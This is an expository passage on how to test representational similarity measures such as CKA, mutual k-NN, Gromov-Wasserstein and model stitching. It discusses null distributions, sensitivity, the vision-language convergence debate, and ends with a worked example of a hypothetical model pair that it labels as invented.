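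In the toy case with three inputs on a line, model Y's inputs can be ordered in six ways. With the pairing fixed, the mismatch between the distance matrices is 0, 0.44, 0.44, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.78 for these orders. The true order gives 0.44, and three of the six orders, including the true one, do at least as well, so the agreement is no better than chance. GW minimises over the pairing, so it is 0 for all six orders.

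No published null for GW seems to exist, but the definition suggests three tests, each of which supports a different claim.

One can **fix the pairing** and compare the mismatch at the true pairing with the mismatch at shuffled pairings. This is a valid permutation test of whether distances between the same inputs are similar in both models. It resembles RSA and is no longer a test of GW.

Shuffling the input labels changes how many inputs the plan matches to themselves, so it gives a usable null distribution for the matching rate. For a one-to-one plan and many inputs, the number of correct matches under random labels follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Four or more correct matches occur by chance about 2% of the time, and five or more about 0.4%, whether there are 100 inputs or 10,000.

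One can compare Y with random point clouds that keep some of its properties but not its shape. A simple way to make them is to write Y in terms of its principal components and shuffle the values of each component separately across inputs. This preserves the variance along each component and the average squared distance, and approximately preserves the participation ratio, but it removes clusters and curved arrangements. If GW between X and the real Y is lower than GW between X and nearly all such clouds, the two models share some shape beyond their spread along different directions.

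The result of the third test depends on which properties the random clouds keep, so any claim based on it has to name them. For two classifiers whose classes are tight and equidistant, the real data easily score better than clouds that keep only the variances, because those clouds have no clusters. Clouds with ten equidistant clusters of the right sizes but random membership have the same GW as the real data, so compared with them the score is no evidence of shared structure. That is the correct conclusion if the question is whether the models group the same photographs together.

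### Would the score fall if the structure differed?

A measure may score two models above chance and still not detect the difference one cares about. Shi and colleagues rank measures by strength to make this precise. If two models put all distances in the same order, they must also have the same neighbour sets and the same spanning tree. Models with the same neighbour sets can still differ in their spanning trees and in the order of all distances.

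CKA is a stronger criterion in this sense only when the agreement is exact. Shi and colleagues work out what happens when independent random noise disturbs every squared distance. For many inputs, CKA falls by a factor of

1/√(1 + σ²/ς²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ς the overall spread of the squared distances after centring. Noise half as large as the spread leaves CKA at 0.89. Yet an input's closest few dozen neighbours usually differ in distance by far less than half the overall spread, so the same noise could replace most of them. A CKA of 0.89 is therefore weak evidence about neighbourhoods.

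CKA can also be low when the structure agrees. Shi and colleagues analyse an idealised case of contrastive learning, in which models learn to place related inputs close together. Two models with different training objectives end up with distances in the same order, but a squared distance of D in one corresponds to 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a setting of the training objective. At t = 0.1, squared distances of 1 and 2 in the first model become 1.99 and 2.00 in the second. All neighbours stay the same, but CKA remains below 1 however much data the models receive. This may partly explain why neighbours seem to converge and CKA does not. However, trained networks do not satisfy the assumptions of the theorems, and some of Shi and colleagues' tests on them contradicted several of the predictions.

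Benchmarks test sensitivity by experiment. *ReSi* (2024) extends Ding and colleagues' 2021 approach to six tests and 24 measures, with graph, language and vision models. Two of the tests check whether the scores follow differences in accuracy and in individual predictions. Three use networks deliberately trained to differ, through random labels, planted shortcuts or altered images. The last checks whether layers are less similar the farther apart they are in the network.

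*ReSi*'s results are meant to guide the choice of measure for a particular domain, architecture or application. A measure that passes for vision models needs a new test before it is used on language models. *ReSi* also tested each measure at only one setting and compared models only within one modality. Its results therefore don't show whether mutual k-NN at k = 10 is sensitive enough to compare image models with language models, the comparison that the convergence debate depends on.

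Such tests may assume what they are meant to measure. Two networks trained on different labels can still have similar representations in some layers, so a measure that finds them similar might be right. A simpler control avoids this problem by damaging the actual representation Y in a known way, for instance by shuffling the photographs within each class or deleting the small components, and recording how far the score drops. If it hardly drops, a high score between X and Y is not evidence that they share the structure that the damage destroyed.

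### Other inputs

A representation depends on both a model and a set of inputs, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out, so models alone are unlikely to explain a score. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured how much the inputs matter for vision models. The similarity of two models on one dataset did not carry over directly to another, but the ranking of model pairs by similarity was more stable. Between pairs of datasets, the similarities of all model pairs had an average correlation of 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), so results on one dataset account for a little over half of the variation on another. Relative similarities were most consistent for models trained on images alone without labels, and least consistent for models trained with class labels.

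The number of inputs matters as well. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, took the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs from the original Platonic experiment and looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. These are the scores between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA:

| Neighbours counted | Among 1,024 pairs | Among 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
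| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, and both models find it because nothing is closer. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the neighbours no longer match even though both are reasonable.

Shi and colleagues reply that this drop is at least partly a matter of scale. Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, whereas ten among 15 million lie far closer, so the score in the larger collection compares models at a finer scale. Koepke and colleagues' own results support this, because the score stays about the same when k grows with the collection so that it always covers the closest 1%. But the drop isn't inevitable, since two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35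 and 0.62 in the larger collections. A vision model and a language model mostly don't agree at this finer scale.

Among 15 million pairs, a score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level, compared with 14 times for the original score. This is very strong evidence of some relationship, but it does not show that the two representations are nearly the same. Identical representations would share all their neighbours at every scale, and a score far below that can still be a large multiple of a tiny chance level.

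This also changes how to interpret the Aristotelian hypothesis, because its "local" neighbourhoods were the closest 1% of a small collection, which Koepke and colleagues regard as coarse structure. When they kept k at 10 and searched a million Wikipedia pairs, stronger language models no longer aligned better with vision. The trend returned when they increased k to 1% of the collection.

The trend has also weakened with newer models. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to the models from the original study and used it to predict the alignment of more recent language models from their scores on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. The predictions were less accurate than guessing the average alignment of the new models. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the old line still explained 30% and 49% of the variation. The vision model stayed the same, which could itself limit alignment.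 However, alignment levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which might also explain the gap. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions increased the agreement between image and language models, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. The agreement was then 83% to 92% of that between two vision models on CKA, but only 51% to 58% on RSA.

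They conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. The ImageNet figures support the claim about details less clearly than the claim about categories. Within classes, RSA between the two kinds of model was 77% to 85% of its level between two vision models. Between class averages it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, agreement falls short about equally within and between classes. Another test supports the claim about details better. RSA was 0.75 when they kept only the three largest directions of variation, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the smaller ones. It fell less when they replaced each class with its average.

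The paired design also has a flaw. When Koepke and colleagues gave each picture several captions, or each caption several pictures, mutual k-NN fell because the closest match to a picture was often another picture with the same caption. The drop came from how the score counts neighbours, so it isn't evidence that the models disagree.

All these datasets contain ordinary inputs or captions for them. Deliberately altered inputs are a harder test, and inverted images can reveal differences between models that look almost identical when compared on photographs.

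### From geometry to information and use

A score that passes all these tests partly justifies concluding that the two layers hold the same information. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that several existing measures describe how well linear readouts from the two representations agree, averaged over many possible targets.

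CKA is the easiest case. Let z be a target with one number for each of the n inputs, such as the brightness of each photograph. A simple readout from centred activations X uses the weights Xᵀz, which are, up to scale, what linear regression gives under a heavy penalty on large weights. Its predictions are XXᵀz, and those from the other model are YYᵀz. If z is drawn at random, with uncorrelated entries of equal variance, the average inner product between the two sets of predictions is, up to scale, the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA computes this sum and divides it by their norms.

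So a high CKA is evidence that two representations carry similar information, but only in the sense that their readouts agree on average over random targets. Both readouts may still predict the target badly, and the average reveals little about any one target. For example, deleting a layer's many small components can leave CKA almost unchanged, even if one of them encoded whether a photograph was taken at night.

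*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* starts from artificial data and adjusts them step by step to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. CKA and linear regression could reach high scores before the variables that mattered for the animals' task could be decoded from the data. The optimisation captured the largest component first, and it picked up smaller ones much sooner with the Procrustes score. A high Procrustes score also implied a high CKA, but the reverse did not hold.

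Such data are artificial compared with two networks trained independently, because nobody optimises ordinary networks to match each other's CKA. They are more relevant when researchers choose the best of many models, layers and settings by the same score that they later report, because selection is a mild form of optimisation. In either case, decoding the variables of interest from both layers is a direct check that requires little work.

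Representations can also differ in geometry even when they are used in the same way. Shi and colleagues study linear autoencoders, which compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. Two training runs can reach equally good solutions that differ by an invertible linear map, and without further constraints their CKA stays below 1 however much data is used. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes this freedom, so the geometry of such a model depends partly on how it was trained.

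### Whether stitching is a better test

Model stitching directly tests whether one model can use another's representations. It joins the lower layers of model X to the upper layers of model Y with a small trainable layer, then measures the accuracy of the combined model. If the combined model is nearly as accurate as Y, the upper layers of Y can use the representations from X. *Model Stitching* (2023) favours this method over geometric scores because accuracy is easier to interpret.

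The same study found that a layer could be stitched successfully to all the layers at earlier relative depths in the other network, although one would expect it to resemble only one or two nearby layers. This makes sense if later layers still contain what the classifier needs, but then successful stitching is weak evidence that two layers correspond.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) attributes the problem to how the joining layer is trained. A layer trained only to produce a correct final answer can send model Y activations quite unlike any that Y normally receives, and still get good accuracy. Stitching trained this way failed to identify which layers of two networks correspond. The paper recommends direct matching instead, where the joining layer learns to reproduce Y's own activations for the same inputs, so that the test again depends partly on geometry.

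The joining layer may even use information that neither model relied on. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls this highly undesirable and proposes a form of stitching that accounts for which input changes each model ignores. In its experiments, this method was better than ordinary stitching at distinguishing models that relied on different cues, and it greatly reduced the use of cues that the models had not learned.

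Stitching can still be useful, but all of this limits what a success means. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), training a stitch on the usual classification loss amounts to minimising the task information that Y has and X lacks, counting only information that the permitted joining layers can extract. The result depends on the task and the kind of joining layer. It also depends on the direction of the stitch, because X may supply all the task information in Y while Y lacks some of the task information in X.

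### Judging a hypothetical pair

Suppose M is a convolutional network and N a transformer, both trained to sort photographs into ten classes. A researcher decides in advance to compare their second-to-last layers, using 100 new photographs from each class. The participation ratios are 40 and 60, so the average CKA after shuffling is √2,400/999, or about 0.05. All the results below are invented.

| Test | Result | Compared with |
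|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.80 | 0.05 shuffled, 0.30 untrained, 0.76 shuffled within classes |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.30 | 0.01 shuffled, 0.05 untrained, 0.10 shuffled within classes |
| Photographs that the GW plan matches to themselves | 60 | 1 by chance, 10 if only the classes are right |
| Mutual k-NN on drawings of the same classes | 0.12 | 0.10 shuffled within classes |
| CKA on images inverted from M, and from N | 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.80 on photographs |
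| Accuracy with M's lower layers stitched into N, by direct matching | 90% | 92% for N alone |
| Accuracy with N's lower layers stitched into M, by direct matching | 78% | 92% for M alone |
| Telling day from night with a linear readout | 91% from M, 56% from N | 50% by guessing |

The CKA of 0.80 is evidence that training led both networks to arrange the photographs by similar categories, since untrained networks reach only 0.30. It is not evidence of any finer shared structure, because scrambling the photographs within each class lowers it only to 0.76.

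The next two rows give evidence about individual photographs. If both models kept the classes apart but arranged each class at random, an input would share 10/99 of its neighbours, or 0.10. The actual score is three times that, although seven in ten neighbours still differ. The GW plan, which is computed without the pairing, also has six times as many correct matches as it would if it got only the classes right. So within a class, both models place some of the same photographs close together. This claim applies only to photographs, because the score for drawings is close to what shared classes alone would give.

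The inverted images are evidence against the claim that the two networks respond to the same features. One network represents these images much like the original photographs, but the other arranges them quite differently. To claim that the networks also behave alike under attack, the researcher would need images attacked against each network separately and against both at once.

Accuracy on these ten classes drops by two percentage points when M's layer replaces N's, but by fourteen when N's replaces M's, so the layers aren't interchangeable. They also don't hold the same information, since a linear readout can tell day from night in M but hardly at all in N.

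The results for this pair support only the claim that the two layers separate the same ten classes and partly agree on which photographs within a class are similar. The general claim that they encode the same structure would also require within-class agreement on the drawings, high scores on images inverted from either network, and successful readouts from both layers for every variable the claim covers.
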